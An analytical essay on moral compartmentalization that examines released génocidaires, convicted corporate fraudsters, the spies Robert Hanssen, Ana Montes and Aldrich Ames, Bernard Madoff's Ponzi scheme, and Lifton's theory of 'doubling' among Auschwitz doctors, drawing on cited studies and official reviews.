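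Age is one possible explanation for a low reoffending rate among génocidaires. According to The Society Pages, a triple murderer named Straton served almost 21 years. A Rwandan defendant of typical age who served that long would be about 55 on release, long past the peak age for violent crime. The Sentencing Project's *A New Lease on Life* reports that people convicted of homicide and other violent crimes rarely commit new violent crimes after long imprisonment. If ordinary murderers also seldom reoffend after such sentences, a low rate among génocidaires does not show that they were a different kind of person. Low rates are also not limited to people who killed for a government. HSToday's *Recidivism rates of convicted terrorists have been considerably lower* describes a study of 848 cases in which convicted terrorists reoffended less than other felons.

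Some perpetrators may have behaved well because people were watching. Janvier Munyaneza, quoted in Hatzfeld's *Together Again*, remembered the first prisoners to return to his part of Rwanda: "You could tell that fear was making them behave nicely." Official monitoring seems to have been limited. The New Times' *Facing the past* identifies the lack of structured follow-up after release as a critical concern. But in a village where everyone knows what a man did, his neighbours may watch him more closely than any official would.

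The change of regime is probably more important. Neubacher, in *Criminology of International Crimes*, argues that atrocities are illegal but often not deviant, because the people around the perpetrator treat them as normal. They also nearly always need a state or another organisation behind them, so a camp guard cannot repeat his crime without a camp. On this view, the same people would obey the law while those around them did, and might kill again if a similar regime came back, which their good behaviour in peacetime cannot rule out.

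Some crimes also go unrecorded. If 10% of the tribunal's 60 released convicts committed a new crime, and one in five of those crimes came to light, we would expect to hear of about one. Violence at home would be especially easy to miss.

The loss of the wartime setting is the best single explanation because it applies in all three places. Age explains little in West Germany, where Krupp was free at 43, and formal supervision does not explain anything among the tribunal's early releases. The wartime-setting explanation has not been properly tested, however. Researchers could start by comparing released perpetrators with men of the same age who had not killed, and with ordinary murderers who had served equally long sentences.

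### Good conduct without remorse

The idea that good deeds offset bad ones does not easily explain a convict who works reliably, obeys the law and regrets nothing, at least if the good deeds are supposed to relieve guilt. It would explain Landžo much better.

Moral disengagement more easily explains the convict who does not repent, provided that his justification survives. In Serbia, governing parties, television and even the Defence Ministry, which published a convicted general's memoirs, helped sustain such justifications. Rwanda's new government rejected the justification for the genocide, and most of the former prisoners Nyseth Nzitatira met expressed remorse. But we would see the same contrast if people in both countries were saying what their neighbours wanted to hear, and Ojdanić's reversal suggests that some were.

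Role morality can explain why officers rose to their feet for prison guards and took their kitchen duties seriously, since they would be meeting the demands of a new role as they had met those of the old one. It explains less well why so many kept defending the war after leaving the army or government, since someone who had only been doing a job could have dropped the subject.

A parochial code better explains that loyalty and the continued hostility to outsiders that Šešelj and Došen displayed. But some of the tribunal's release decisions credited prisoners with a positive attitude to other nationalities, which we would not expect from people with a parochial code unless they were showing it to get released.

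Speer is the clearest example of someone feigning decency, because his reputation for repentance rested on lies. Openly unrepentant convicts are less likely to have been pretending, but for years they had little reason to, because denying a crime hardly affected when the tribunal released them. Now that showing remorse can help a prisoner get out early, it is weaker evidence that he feels it.

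## What were convicted corporate fraudsters like before and outside their crimes?

Researchers have used the arrest records of people convicted of fraud in American courts to see what they did before and after their crimes. These records are a good test of the usual image of the corporate fraudster as a respectable person with a clean past who commits a single crime, at work.

The image of the corporate fraudster as a respectable person owes a lot to the sociologist Edwin Sutherland, who introduced the term "white-collar crime" in 1939. According to Price and Norris's *White-Collar Crime* (2009), he meant crimes that respectable, high-status people commit in the course of their work, so his white-collar criminals were respectable by definition. Later definitions describe the act rather than the offender. The FBI's covers illegal acts that depend on deceit, concealment or violation of trust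 and not on force, which includes both a chief executive falsifying the accounts and an unemployed man lying on a loan application.

### How many had a record?

*White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (1990) used a broad definition of this second kind and covered people convicted in seven federal court districts between 1976 and 1978. Prior convictions were common among people convicted of nearly every offence, from 19% for bribery to 46% for credit fraud. The exception was antitrust offenders, who had conspired with competitors to fix prices or rig bids.

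In a longer report under the same title, Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1993) traced the FBI arrest records of 993 such offenders up to 1990. Of these, 48.3% were repeat offenders, meaning they had more than one arrest on record. The other arrest could come before or after the conviction that put them in the study, and could be for something as minor as drunk driving. About 35% had an earlier arrest and 30% a later one, and some had both. The FBI supplied no record for three in ten of the original sample. Those people tended to be older and to have fewer prior arrests, so the true share of repeat offenders was probably somewhat lower.

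Most of these offenders were not executives. Only 30% of the main sample were owners or officers of a business, and Weisburd and colleagues show how much the picture varies by offence:

| Offence | Owners or officers | Unemployed | Median assets | Prior conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 71% | 0% | $200,000 | 8% |
| Securities fraud | 68% | 3% | $57,500 | 25% |
| Bribery | 37% | 18% | $45,000 | 18% |
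| Tax fraud | 33% | 12% | $49,500 | 37% |
| Credit fraud | 32% | 24% | $7,000 | 46% |
| Mail and wire fraud | 28% | 25% | $2,000 | 41% |
| False claims | 16% | 25% | $4,000 | 45% |
| Bank embezzlement | 16% | 3% | $2,000 | 22% |

The high figures come mostly from offences whose perpetrators had little money and often no job. Bank embezzlers were just as poor but had fewer convictions, presumably because banks check people's records before hiring. Companies likewise rarely promote people with known convictions, so an executive's clean record must partly reflect how executives are selected.

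Antitrust and securities offenders come closest to Sutherland's idea. The antitrust offenders largely fit the image of the respectable first offender. The securities offenders fit it less well, since a quarter of them already had a conviction, compared with 81% of people convicted of common crimes in the same research project. But the general public is a more relevant comparison for a claim about ordinary decency, and Price and Norris report that white-collar offenders as a whole had more prior convictions than the public did.

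A clean criminal record is also weak evidence that someone has lived honestly. Weisburd and colleagues point out that prosecutors sometimes bring a civil case instead of a criminal one, and that a land fraud lasting several years may lead to a single arrest. One offender in their study, a 19-year-old who worked in a bank's mail room, had only one arrest, for stealing securities and bonds worth $250,000. But his school had already suspended him for stealing cheques and mail from other students, and the probation officer concluded that he had a history of stealing and lying.

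### The minister and the price-fixer

Weisburd and colleagues studied the offenders' lives using the reports that probation officers write for judges before sentencing. About 69% of those with a single arrest were still in their first marriage, compared with 48% of the repeat offenders. Those with a single arrest were also more likely to own a home (55% against 37%) and less likely to have a drug problem (6% against 17%). These are signs of a stable life more than of moral conduct, since a man can stay married for decades and treat his wife badly.

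Weisburd and colleagues call one group in the reports "crisis responders", because they broke the law when they or their businesses were in trouble. An ordained minister who ran a non-profit organisation issued fraudulent securities to get it through a financial crisis. The probation officer described him as a devoted Christian and a conscientious father of three. A bank teller with four children took $1,200 when her family faced eviction. Another group, the "opportunity takers", broke the law when they saw a chance to. One man had spent eighteen years as a post office clerk before he became a full-time stock trader during a boom and, by his own account, gave in to the advice of people who were getting rich around him.

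This evidence is more reliable than a perpetrator's daughter's account, because probation officers had no stake in the offender's reputation and sometimes said they did not believe him. However, they relied partly on family and friends, and the defendants were hoping for lighter sentences. The strongest support for these descriptions is that the offenders had no other arrests on record, in most cases for ten years or more after the conviction.

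Many of these cases are not really moral compartmentalization, which requires a lasting pattern. The teller's theft looks like a lapse under pressure. Price-fixing is a better candidate, because a conspiracy has to be kept going. One steel executive, a college graduate with a stable marriage and three children, denied knowing of any conspiracy and said that he had taken part in "ordinary business contacts". The probation officer thought he had used his company's market power to coordinate and police the scheme. If the officer was right, the executive did wrong at work over some period while leading a conventional life elsewhere. (How he behaved at home is another matter, and a sentencing report is unlikely to settle it.)

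At the other extreme, 159 people, about 16% of the sample, had at least six arrests. Sixty-four of them had been arrested for a violent crime, such as assault or robbery. Weisburd and colleagues call most of this group "deviance seekers". Their fraud was one of many kinds of wrongdoing, so there is no compartmentalization to explain. "Opportunity seekers" fell in between. They usually had only a few arrests and also blamed a crisis or a special chance, but the probation officers didn't quite believe their stories.

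### Personality tests in prison

Psychologists have studied whether fraudsters differ in character from colleagues who obeyed the law. In 1993, Collins and Schmidt compared 365 men in federal prison for white-collar offences with 344 people in positions of authority in business. They found large differences, which they put down to "social conscientiousness", the ability to make decisions that benefit other people.

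At face value, this counts against the idea that fraudsters are usually ordinary people outside their crimes. Price and Norris report that the prisoners were less responsible, less dependable and more inclined to disregard rules. The best single measure was an integrity test, a questionnaire designed to detect dishonesty. Low scores on it are also associated with absenteeism and drug abuse at work. But the prisoners had committed a wide range of offences, so the study partly compares successful business people with the kind of offender who was unemployed and had $2,000.

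A German study, *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime* (Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues, 2006), compared 76 prisoners who had held high-level positions with 150 working managers. The prisoners had caused average losses of about $1.9 million. As the researchers predicted, they valued pleasure more than the managers did, had more narcissistic traits, and were more willing to cheat someone in four written scenarios. Unexpectedly, they also scored higher on conscientiousness, after adjusting for the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself.

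This does not flatly contradict the American result, because, as Blickle and colleagues note, Collins and Schmidt never measured conscientiousness in the usual sense. That personality trait includes orderliness, self-discipline and striving for achievement, all of which a large fraud may require. Blickle and colleagues suggest that senior offenders combine high conscientiousness with low integrity, although they had no German integrity test to check the claim about integrity. If they are right, a fraudster's reputation as a hard-working and reliable colleague is poor evidence of moral compartmentalization, because the same qualities would help him commit the crime.

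Other studies have produced different results. *An Investigation of Big Five Personality and Propensity to Commit White-Collar Crime* found that less conscientious accounting students had a higher propensity to offend, but it relied on a questionnaire given to 357 students at an Australian university, not on people who had committed fraud. In *Biopsychosocial Factors That Discriminate Between White Collar Offenders and Business Professionals*, Zukow found that offenders scored lower on narcissism than the professionals, whereas the German offenders in Blickle's study had scored higher. Zukow's offenders also tended to be women, while nearly all of Blickle's were men. The term "white-collar offender" covers such different people that we should not expect one personality profile to fit them all.

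Walters and Geyer (2004), in *Criminal Thinking and Identity in Male White-Collar Offenders*, handled this problem better by dividing offenders according to their records. They recruited 57 men serving time for white-collar offences in a minimum-security federal prison camp. Of these, 34 had no history of other crime and 23 (about 40%) had at least one earlier arrest for something else. The men with only white-collar crimes showed less criminal thinking and identified less with other criminals. In a larger replication, Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker, in *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders*, studied 39 offenders with purely white-collar records and 88 with mixed ones. A study that combines the two groups could easily miss people whose wrongdoing was confined to work.

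The prison studies tested people only after their conviction, which is a serious weakness. Prison may change how people see themselves, and the cleverest fraudsters may never go there. Prisoners also have reason to look good, since in Germany they can apply for release after two-thirds of their sentence. Blickle and colleagues found that the offenders gave more flattering answers than the managers. In their statistical model, this tendency added 29 percentage points to the variation explained, whereas conscientiousness at first added only 3. The conscientiousness result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for flattering answers, and it would be unwise to rely much on that result without a replication.

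### Infidelity and misconduct at work

A better test would use private behaviour that people did not expect researchers to see. In 2015 hackers released the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking discreet affairs. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to records of misconduct at work.

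In each of the first three settings, Griffin and colleagues compared people with a record of misconduct, or an accusation of it, to similar people without one. Among 960 Chicago policemen with substantial complaints against them, 2.9% had paid for the site, compared with 1.3% of policemen of similar age and experience in the same districts. Among 1,319 male financial advisers with a record of misconduct, 3.3% had paid, compared with 1.4% of their matched colleagues. The third group was 613 defendants sued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, over matters such as insider trading and accounting fraud. Of these, 4.1% had paid, compared with 2.3% of financial advisers of the same sex and similar age in the same counties. This last difference could more easily be due to chance, but it grew when the researchers included unpaid accounts.

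The fourth setting is the most relevant to corporate fraud. In a typical year, 5.6% of the public companies in the sample either faced a class action lawsuit from investors or had misstated their accounts. The risk was about twice as high (5.6 percentage points higher) if the chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site. Neither event proves fraud, since investors can sue without good cause and accounts can be wrong by mistake. Use of the site by other top executives did not predict these events, so the result is less likely to merely reflect a company's culture.

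These results count against the idea that people who do wrong at work are typically as faithful to their partners as everyone else. Griffin and colleagues go further and argue that their findings are evidence against the view that ethics are mostly situational. That conclusion is too strong, because a doubled risk can come from a weak correlation. In the bell-curve model used earlier for mass killers, doubling a 5.6% risk among the few per cent of companies with such an executive implies a correlation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. If harmfulness and decency were linked that weakly, more than a third of the most harmful 5% of people would still be more decent than the typical person.

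The true link is probably stronger than this, because missed cases of infidelity and misconduct usually hide part of a real connection. Griffin and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of men have an affair at some point, so most unfaithful husbands would not appear among the site's paying users. Much misconduct at work also goes undetected. But infidelity is only one form of private wrongdoing, and an unusual one, because it involves keeping a secret from someone close. People who are good at keeping secrets, or who enjoy risk, may be more willing to deceive both a spouse and investors without being unkind or dishonest in other ways. The executives' use of the site had little relation to corporate decisions not usually linked to misconduct, which is some evidence that love of risk alone does not explain the link.

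Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and chief financial officers with a record of legal infractions were also more likely to commit fraud. Griffin and colleagues found that infidelity predicted corporate trouble even after taking such infractions into account, so executives with legal records don't fully account for the link with infidelity.

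Davidson and colleagues also found no relation between executives' ownership of luxury goods and committing fraud. This fits poorly with the German finding that offenders cared more about pleasure, and it suggests that not every private trait we might disapprove of is linked to fraud. However, executives who owned luxury goods did run companies with looser controls, which could make it easier for other people to commit fraud or make mistakes.

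### Whose fraud stays at work?

The records and behavioural studies suggest that some fraudsters do wrong in only one part of their lives, but fewer than the stereotype implies. About 52% of Weisburd's sample had no other arrest. That is probably close to an upper limit on the share whose crime was isolated, because arrest records miss undetected fraud, lying and cruelty at home. Some of those people had committed only one crime, under pressure, which needs less explanation than years of wrongdoing alongside an otherwise decent life.

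Rank may matter less than the part someone played in the scheme. Price and Norris describe interviews with 45 experts on white-collar crime, including prosecutors and defence lawyers. Most of the experts sorted offenders into leaders and followers. They saw the leaders as arrogant, entitled and greedy. They agreed less about the followers, whom they described as passive and naive, and some speculated that these people would not have offended in a company with better leadership. These are impressions, and defence lawyers have often spent years presenting their clients as followers. But the distinction makes sense, because someone can go along with a fraud without being generally willing to deceive people.

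Even when a crime is confined to work, it can affect the rest of a person's life. Walter Pavlo, a manager who stole more than $6 million from the telecoms company MCI WorldCom, was a rising star at 32. He later said that he had "no happiness" in that period, and he was sedating himself with antidepressants and alcohol. Pavlo now lectures on his crimes and has a book to sell, so he has some reason to tell a story of inner torment. If the story is true, his conscience, or at least his fear of discovery, troubled him outside work, much as the shootings troubled the drinkers of Battalion 101 when they were off duty.

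The best candidates for moral compartmentalization are long-term price-fixers and followers in corporate schemes, especially those with no other offence on record. Compartmentalization poorly describes offenders with long and varied records, and may not describe executives who already had a conviction. Researchers could test it more directly by checking whether executives who falsified accounts for years also cheated on their own taxes, or broke promises in divorce settlements, more often than honest executives at similar companies.

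## How did long-running spies and Ponzi schemers keep up double lives?

Some people do serious harm for years without their families or closest colleagues knowing. Their good conduct is harder to interpret than that of a camp officer whose wife knew where he worked, because a reputation for honesty or devotion helps them keep the secret.

A spy can conceal his work without compartmentalizing, because he knows exactly what he is hiding and can lie about it without any division in his mind. He also compartmentalizes if he behaves decently in parts of his life that have nothing to do with spying. The best evidence of this would be good conduct that was useless as cover or made discovery more likely.

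### Robert Hanssen at home

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career countering Soviet and Russian intelligence. He spied for Moscow in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), which drew on interviews with Hanssen, his relatives and his colleagues, called him the most damaging spy in the FBI's history. He exposed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed, and Moscow paid him more than half a million dollars.

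Hanssen's colleagues saw a married father of six who went to mass every day, belonged to the conservative Catholic organisation Opus Dei and held strongly anti-Communist views. He had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling. Ohlson, a fellow agent who knew him for 20 years, recalls in *My Friend, the Spy* how much Hanssen's devotion to his family and church impressed him. Ohlson noticed no hint of the spying and concluded that Hanssen "compartmentalized himself masterfully". But his evidence is mainly about how well Hanssen hid things, and doesn't show that he was decent outside his spying.

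Much of what came out after Hanssen's arrest suggests that his wrongdoing was not confined to espionage and that he was willing to use the people closest to him. He had a long relationship with a stripper, for whom he bought a Mercedes. According to Ohlson, he posted sexual stories about himself and his wife on the internet under their real names, and he installed a camera so that his oldest friend, Jack Hoschouer, could watch the couple in their bedroom. He also suggested that the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, try to recruit Hoschouer, then a military attaché.

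He behaved badly at the office too. The FBI suspended him for five days after he dragged a female employee down a hallway, according to The Spectator's *The imperfect spy*. During six unsupervised years in a liaison job at the State Department, he spent hours of the working day watching films and visiting friends.

### Was his faith a cover?

The strongest evidence that Hanssen's religion was sincere is his confession to a priest in 1981, which he would have had little reason to make if his faith had been only a front. His wife, Bonnie, had found him in the basement with a message from Soviet military intelligence, and he played down to her what he had done. By his own account, he confessed to an Opus Dei priest within days. The priest absolved him, told him he did not have to turn himself in and suggested giving the money to charity. Hanssen said he stopped spying and made several donations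 of $1,000 to an order of nuns.

However, this story comes from Hanssen, and four years later he volunteered to spy for the KGB. He gave a similar explanation for stopping again in 1991, citing guilt and confession. The Justice Department investigators were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new hunt for spies. He also told them that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very high. That fits someone restrained more by fear of exposure than by conscience, although in 1993 he recklessly approached a Russian officer in person.

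His faith was probably real but did little to restrain him. Confession may even have made it easier to carry on, by relieving whatever guilt he felt. The Spectator (2002) describes an earlier episode in which his wife discovered his infidelity and forgave him after he confessed and expressed contrition. He also seems to have minimized the harm in his own mind. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, quotes his remark that in the march of history "a little espionage" doesn't "amount to a hill of beans".

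Hanssen's motives remain disputed. The psychiatrist David Charney, who interviewed him for the defence, told CBS News that spies often act out of an "intolerable sense of personal failure" when other things are also going wrong. The Justice Department investigators agreed that low self-esteem mattered, along with money and a lifelong fascination with espionage, but they gave more weight to flaws he already had when he joined the FBI. They also thought he lacked conventional moral restraints. *Policing and Psychopathy* (Sanford and Arrigo, 2007) examines whether psychopathy can explain his behaviour. His treatment of his wife and best friend makes psychopathy more plausible for him than for Höss, but it is not enough for a diagnosis.

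The people who could best say what Robert Hanssen was like in private have mostly stayed silent. The American Conservative criticises Wiehl's biography for including nothing from Bonnie Hanssen or the family's fellow parishioners. Without their accounts, it is hard to know whether he was a good father, and fatherhood is the part of his life where compartmentalization remains most plausible.

### What the FBI could have noticed

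Many of Hanssen's faults were visible long before his arrest. One supervisor thought him the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI. Hanssen often told secrets to people who had no need to know them. After he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector, someone reported the breach to a supervisor, but nobody wrote it down or took formal action. Colleagues informally tried to limit what he could see. Later he broke into colleagues' computers, and the FBI accepted his explanation that he was exposing a security flaw.

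In 1990 Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Bonnie Hanssen had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in her husband's dresser drawer. Wauck told a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up, which never happened.

A supervisor might understandably dismiss one such report. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 5,000 is a spy, and that a spy is 20 times as likely as an honest agent to show a given warning sign, such as unexplained cash. After one sign, the chance that the agent is a spy is only about 0.4%, so a supervisor who assumes an innocent explanation will nearly always be right. After two independent signs the chance is about 7%, and after three it is about 62%. The FBI had no central office that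 collected such reports about its agents, so nobody could put the signs together.

Even a 0.4% chance would have justified a simple check, given the harm a spy can do. Hanssen had been depositing KGB money in an account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. But the FBI's security programme relied on trust. In 25 years the FBI never asked him to take a polygraph (lie detector) test or fill in a financial disclosure form, and it reinvestigated his background only once. It also trusted itself as an institution. When its sources kept disappearing, it spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees before late 2000.

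### Bernard Madoff

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones and passes the payments off as profits. Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street trader, confessed in December 2008 to running one worth billions of dollars, with more than 4,000 client accounts.

Part of Bernard Madoff's professional life was legitimate. His firm had a well-known market-making business that stood ready to buy and sell shares for other traders. He also served on advisory committees of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that should have caught him. This work may have been sincere, but it also gave him the reputation that made the fraud believable. A spy's diligence at the office is similarly hard to interpret, since it can come from real commitment and still serve as cover.

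Most of the evidence about Madoff's family comes from Madoff himself. In ABC7 News' *Madoff reveals more in New York mag interview*, he describes his relatives' disbelief and tears when he confessed to them. His son Mark later took his own life, and Madoff said he cried for more than two weeks. There is little reason to doubt his grief, but he had an obvious motive to present his family as innocent, and investigators suspected that relatives and senior employees had helped him, perhaps without realising it.

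Madoff loved his family, yet he exposed them to the risk of disgrace for years. He also defrauded charities, including that of the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. Concealment explains most of what is known about him. He may also have compartmentalized, but showing that would require evidence of how he behaved in matters unconnected with money or his reputation.

### Six complaints and two articles

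The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the regulator had missed Madoff's fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Kotz reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and knew of two sceptical articles published in 2001. The 2005 version of one complaint was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff's returns were far too steady, and he claimed to trade more options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) than seemed possible.

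The SEC examined Madoff's investment business three times and investigated it twice. The surest way to expose a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent party whether the trades took place, and the SEC never did this properly. In 1992 it got trading records from Madoff instead of from the clearing house that held them. In a later examination, a financial institution replied that his account had shown no activity for the period, but the official who received the reply did not follow up. Staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions and then accepted his explanations.

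Madoff's standing was one reason he could keep up his double life. Kotz told senators that junior staff had been "too trusting" and that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme" (The Washington Times, 2009). One examiner quoted in Fox News' *Report Shows Investigators Botched Madoff Probes* found him charming "except when he was angry with us", and Madoff made a point of mentioning the senior SEC officials he knew.

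Reputation is only part of the explanation. Kotz also found that the teams were inexperienced and planned their work badly. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told one of them about the other. Several private firms had no legal power to demand documents, but they looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. They knew his reputation too, but they had their own or their clients' money at stake.

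The SEC's inadequate examinations helped Madoff bring in more money and made later accusations seem less plausible. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some took the absence of a finding as evidence that he was honest. But the SEC had never made the check that could have exposed him.

### Ana Montes and Aldrich Ames

Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in 2001. She seems to have had less to hide in her private life than Hanssen. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes a quiet, frugal woman who lived alone in a modest flat and won awards for her work. It found that, unlike Hanssen and Ames, she was not motivated by greed or a fascination with espionage. She said she would have refused payment.

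Montes said that American policy in Central America was killing innocent people and that she had a moral duty to help Nicaragua and Cuba. If she was telling the truth, she spied because of her morals rather than by setting them aside. Investigators accepted that she had moral motives but thought her morality misguided, and they also blamed an immature personality and a wish to retaliate against authority. Her colleagues knew something of her political views, and one thought her disloyal, but a 1996 security review found too little to justify going further.

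Her account is open to some doubt, because Montes insisted that the Cubans had no part in her decision to join the agency, while her own lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had directed her to apply. Even so, her modest life fits a political motive better than a financial one. Sources who described her as loyal and "very moral" in a 1980 background check may have been right at the time, since the Cubans did not recruit her until 1984.

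Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, kept up a much less respectable front. The Pentagon investigators estimated that Moscow paid him up to $2.5 million over nine years. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says* mentions reports of alcoholism, sudden displays of wealth and alleged breaches of CIA rules. He still escaped detection for almost a decade. According to The Moscow Times' *Ames Case*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found the CIA "excessively tolerant" of serious misconduct among its employees. His case shows that a spy can go undetected without seeming respectable if his employer routinely overlooks misconduct.

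Stricter checks might have caught Ames or deterred Hanssen, but they would not necessarily have caught Montes. She passed a polygraph, and a review of her finances would have found little because she was not spying for money.

### Was the secret a burden?

People who lead double lives often describe them afterwards as a strain. Newsday's *Madoff says SEC had no clue he was running massive Ponzie scheme* reports that Madoff told Kotz in prison he wished he had been caught "six or eight years" earlier. He could have ended the strain at any time by confessing, but he carried on for more than two years after a scare in 2006, when he thought the SEC was about to expose him. By the time he told his family, he could no longer repay what he owed.

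Hanssen's experience was more mixed, as spying seems to have relieved tension as well as caused it. He repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name, which suggests that he worried about discovery. Yet he also called espionage an "addiction" and said he craved its excitement. According to Ohlson's summary of Charney's conversations with him, Hanssen compared spying to a cork coming out of a bottle. He went back to it in 1999 after more than seven years without a successful contact, when he was also badly in debt.

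Montes gave up more of her ordinary life. She avoided close relationships and said the awards from her employer embarrassed her somewhat. In all three cases, it is hard to tell how much of the distress came from guilt, isolation or fear of prison. All three also gave their accounts after their arrest, when expressing regret could win them some sympathy.

### The spies nobody caught

Larger studies of espionage reveal more about who spied and why than about how spies treated other people. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre has kept a database of American spies since 1987. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) used its files on 173 people, which came largely from public sources. Secrecy News' *The Changing Face* reports that the study identified divided loyalties as a motive, although 65% of the spies had been born in the United States. *The Expanding Spectrum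 of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) extended the research to 2015.

To test for compartmentalization, researchers would need to know whether spies were more likely to cheat on their spouses, neglect their work or mistreat staff than colleagues with similar access. They would also have to allow for spies nobody has identified. One counterintelligence official told the Pentagon investigators that "we only really catch the dumb spies" and that catching Montes had taken luck. Hanssen was not very cautious, but Ohlson believes that the FBI would never have caught him without the KGB's file on him, which it obtained from a retired Russian officer. Madoff's fraud came to light only after he confessed to his family.

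## Did a second self do the killing?

Unlike spies and swindlers, who had to hide what they did, the doctors at Auschwitz worked in full view of their colleagues and superiors. They stood on the railway ramp and decided which of the arriving Jews would go straight to the gas chambers, by most estimates more than 70% of them. Some were also affectionate husbands and fathers. The best-known explanation of how they managed both is doubling, Lifton's (1986) argument in *The Nazi Doctors* that each doctor formed a second self to do the killing.

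### Whom Lifton interviewed

Lifton developed the theory from a long series of interviews, which he describes in *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (1982). He began in late 1977 and spoke to 28 former Nazi doctors and one pharmacist in Germany and Austria. Most gave him at least two to four hours, and he spent thirty hours or more with some. A well-known professor of psychiatry in Munich wrote to introduce him, and about 70% of those approached agreed to talk. Lifton also interviewed 80 Auschwitz survivors who had done medical work in the camp, most of them prisoner doctors. He checked much of what the Nazi doctors told him against other people's accounts and early records.

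Only five of the 28 doctors had ever worked in a concentration camp. Six had taken part in the "euthanasia" programme, and the rest were mostly officials and racial theorists. What the theory says about the inner lives of camp doctors therefore rests on very few interviews with such men, plus what prisoners saw of the others. The prisoners are good witnesses to how a doctor behaved in the camp, but they never saw him at home. (The Polish maids who worked for SS families had the opposite problem.)

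### How doubling works

In Lifton's account, a doctor arrived at Auschwitz with more or less ordinary medical ethics, and what he saw there frightened and disoriented him. During a transition period he formed an "Auschwitz self" that could function in the camp, and his first selections confirmed it. His colleagues had already adapted and expected him to do the same. Lifton calls the camp an "atrocity-producing situation", one in which the average newcomer will commit atrocities or become associated with them.

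Lifton gives doubling five characteristics. First, the two selves are partly independent and partly connected. The Auschwitz self had to function free of the doctor's old standards, but the doctor needed his earlier self to keep seeing himself as a humane physician, husband and father. Second, the new self was complete, covering everything he did in the camp. Third, he experienced it as a way of surviving in a place full of death. Fourth, it did the "dirty work", which spared him guilt. Fifth, the process took place largely outside his awareness and changed his moral consciousness.

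Lifton says that the doctor knew he was selecting people but did not interpret this as murder, while his earlier self disowned whatever the Auschwitz self did. "Outside awareness" therefore does not mean that the doctor forgot anything. The Auschwitz self was in charge on most days, but the earlier self came out at odd moments and in contact with family and friends outside the camp.

Doubling creates a complete second self, which distinguishes it from "splitting", an older psychoanalytic term for cutting off part of the mind so that it stops responding. Lifton grants that the doctors numbed their feelings, but he argues that numbness alone cannot explain how a man takes part in routine killing for a year or two, because that requires a whole functioning self. Doubling also differs from multiple personality, which probably starts in childhood.

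Lifton also does not think the doctors had a classic antisocial character, because they were adapting to an institution and had not behaved this way all their lives. He compares doubling to a tree with healthy roots and trunk. Two branches separate high up, and one rots in a way that lets the other grow normally. If conditions improve, the two branches can merge again.

Lifton insists that a second self does not excuse the doctor. He compares him to Faust, who makes a bargain with the devil and has to answer for it. The doctor took part in the killing in return for the benefits of adapting to Auschwitz, and he remains responsible even if he did not fully understand what was happening to him. Lifton's evidence supports holding the doctors responsible. He thinks most of them could have arranged to leave if they had felt strongly enough, although the usual alternative was the Eastern Front,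 where many would have died.

### Three doctors

Ernst B. was the Auschwitz doctor prisoners liked best. He shook hands with prisoner doctors, saved many lives and refused to take part in selections, and after the war the prisoners' testimony led to his acquittal. He seems to be the "Dr. A" of Lifton's 1982 article. Dr. A wanted to leave as soon as he arrived, but his superior persuaded him to stay by promising that he would not have to select anyone. He settled in after three weeks of fighting off anxiety and guilty dreams about a Jewish school friend. When the chief doctor later ordered him to make selections anyway, he went to Berlin and told a senior medical officer that he was psychologically incapable of it. The officer, himself "a family man", excused him.

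Lifton thinks that Ernst B. doubled only to a limited extent, because he avoided selections. But when Lifton interviewed him more than thirty years later, Ernst B. explained the burning of corpses as an engineering problem and became a little excited as he went into the details. He compared the capacity of the crematoria to an ordinary problem of sewerage. He also remained sympathetic to Josef Mengele. In a later interview, Lifton was appalled by what he heard.

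These facts do not fit the idea of two separate selves very well. Ernst B. was kind to prisoners inside the camp, where the Auschwitz self should have been in charge, and he still talked like a camp doctor decades after he had any need to. It seems simpler to say that he was a fairly decent man whom Auschwitz changed permanently.

Mengele adapted so quickly that Lifton wondered whether he needed to double at all. Lifton decided that Mengele must have doubled, because he befriended children and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself. One Polish survivor said that Mengele was as gentle as a father with the twins he studied, and two surviving twins compared him to Jekyll and Hyde. When one girl caught diphtheria, he gave her special care and medicine, and people thought he liked her very much. After she recovered, he had her killed so that an autopsy could confirm that she had syphilis.

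Mengele wanted the girl alive while he was studying her and dead when he wanted the autopsy, so his care and the murder served the same research. His affection may also have been real, but if so, it meant very little to him compared with his work. His conduct was horrifying, but a man can act this way without having a second self.

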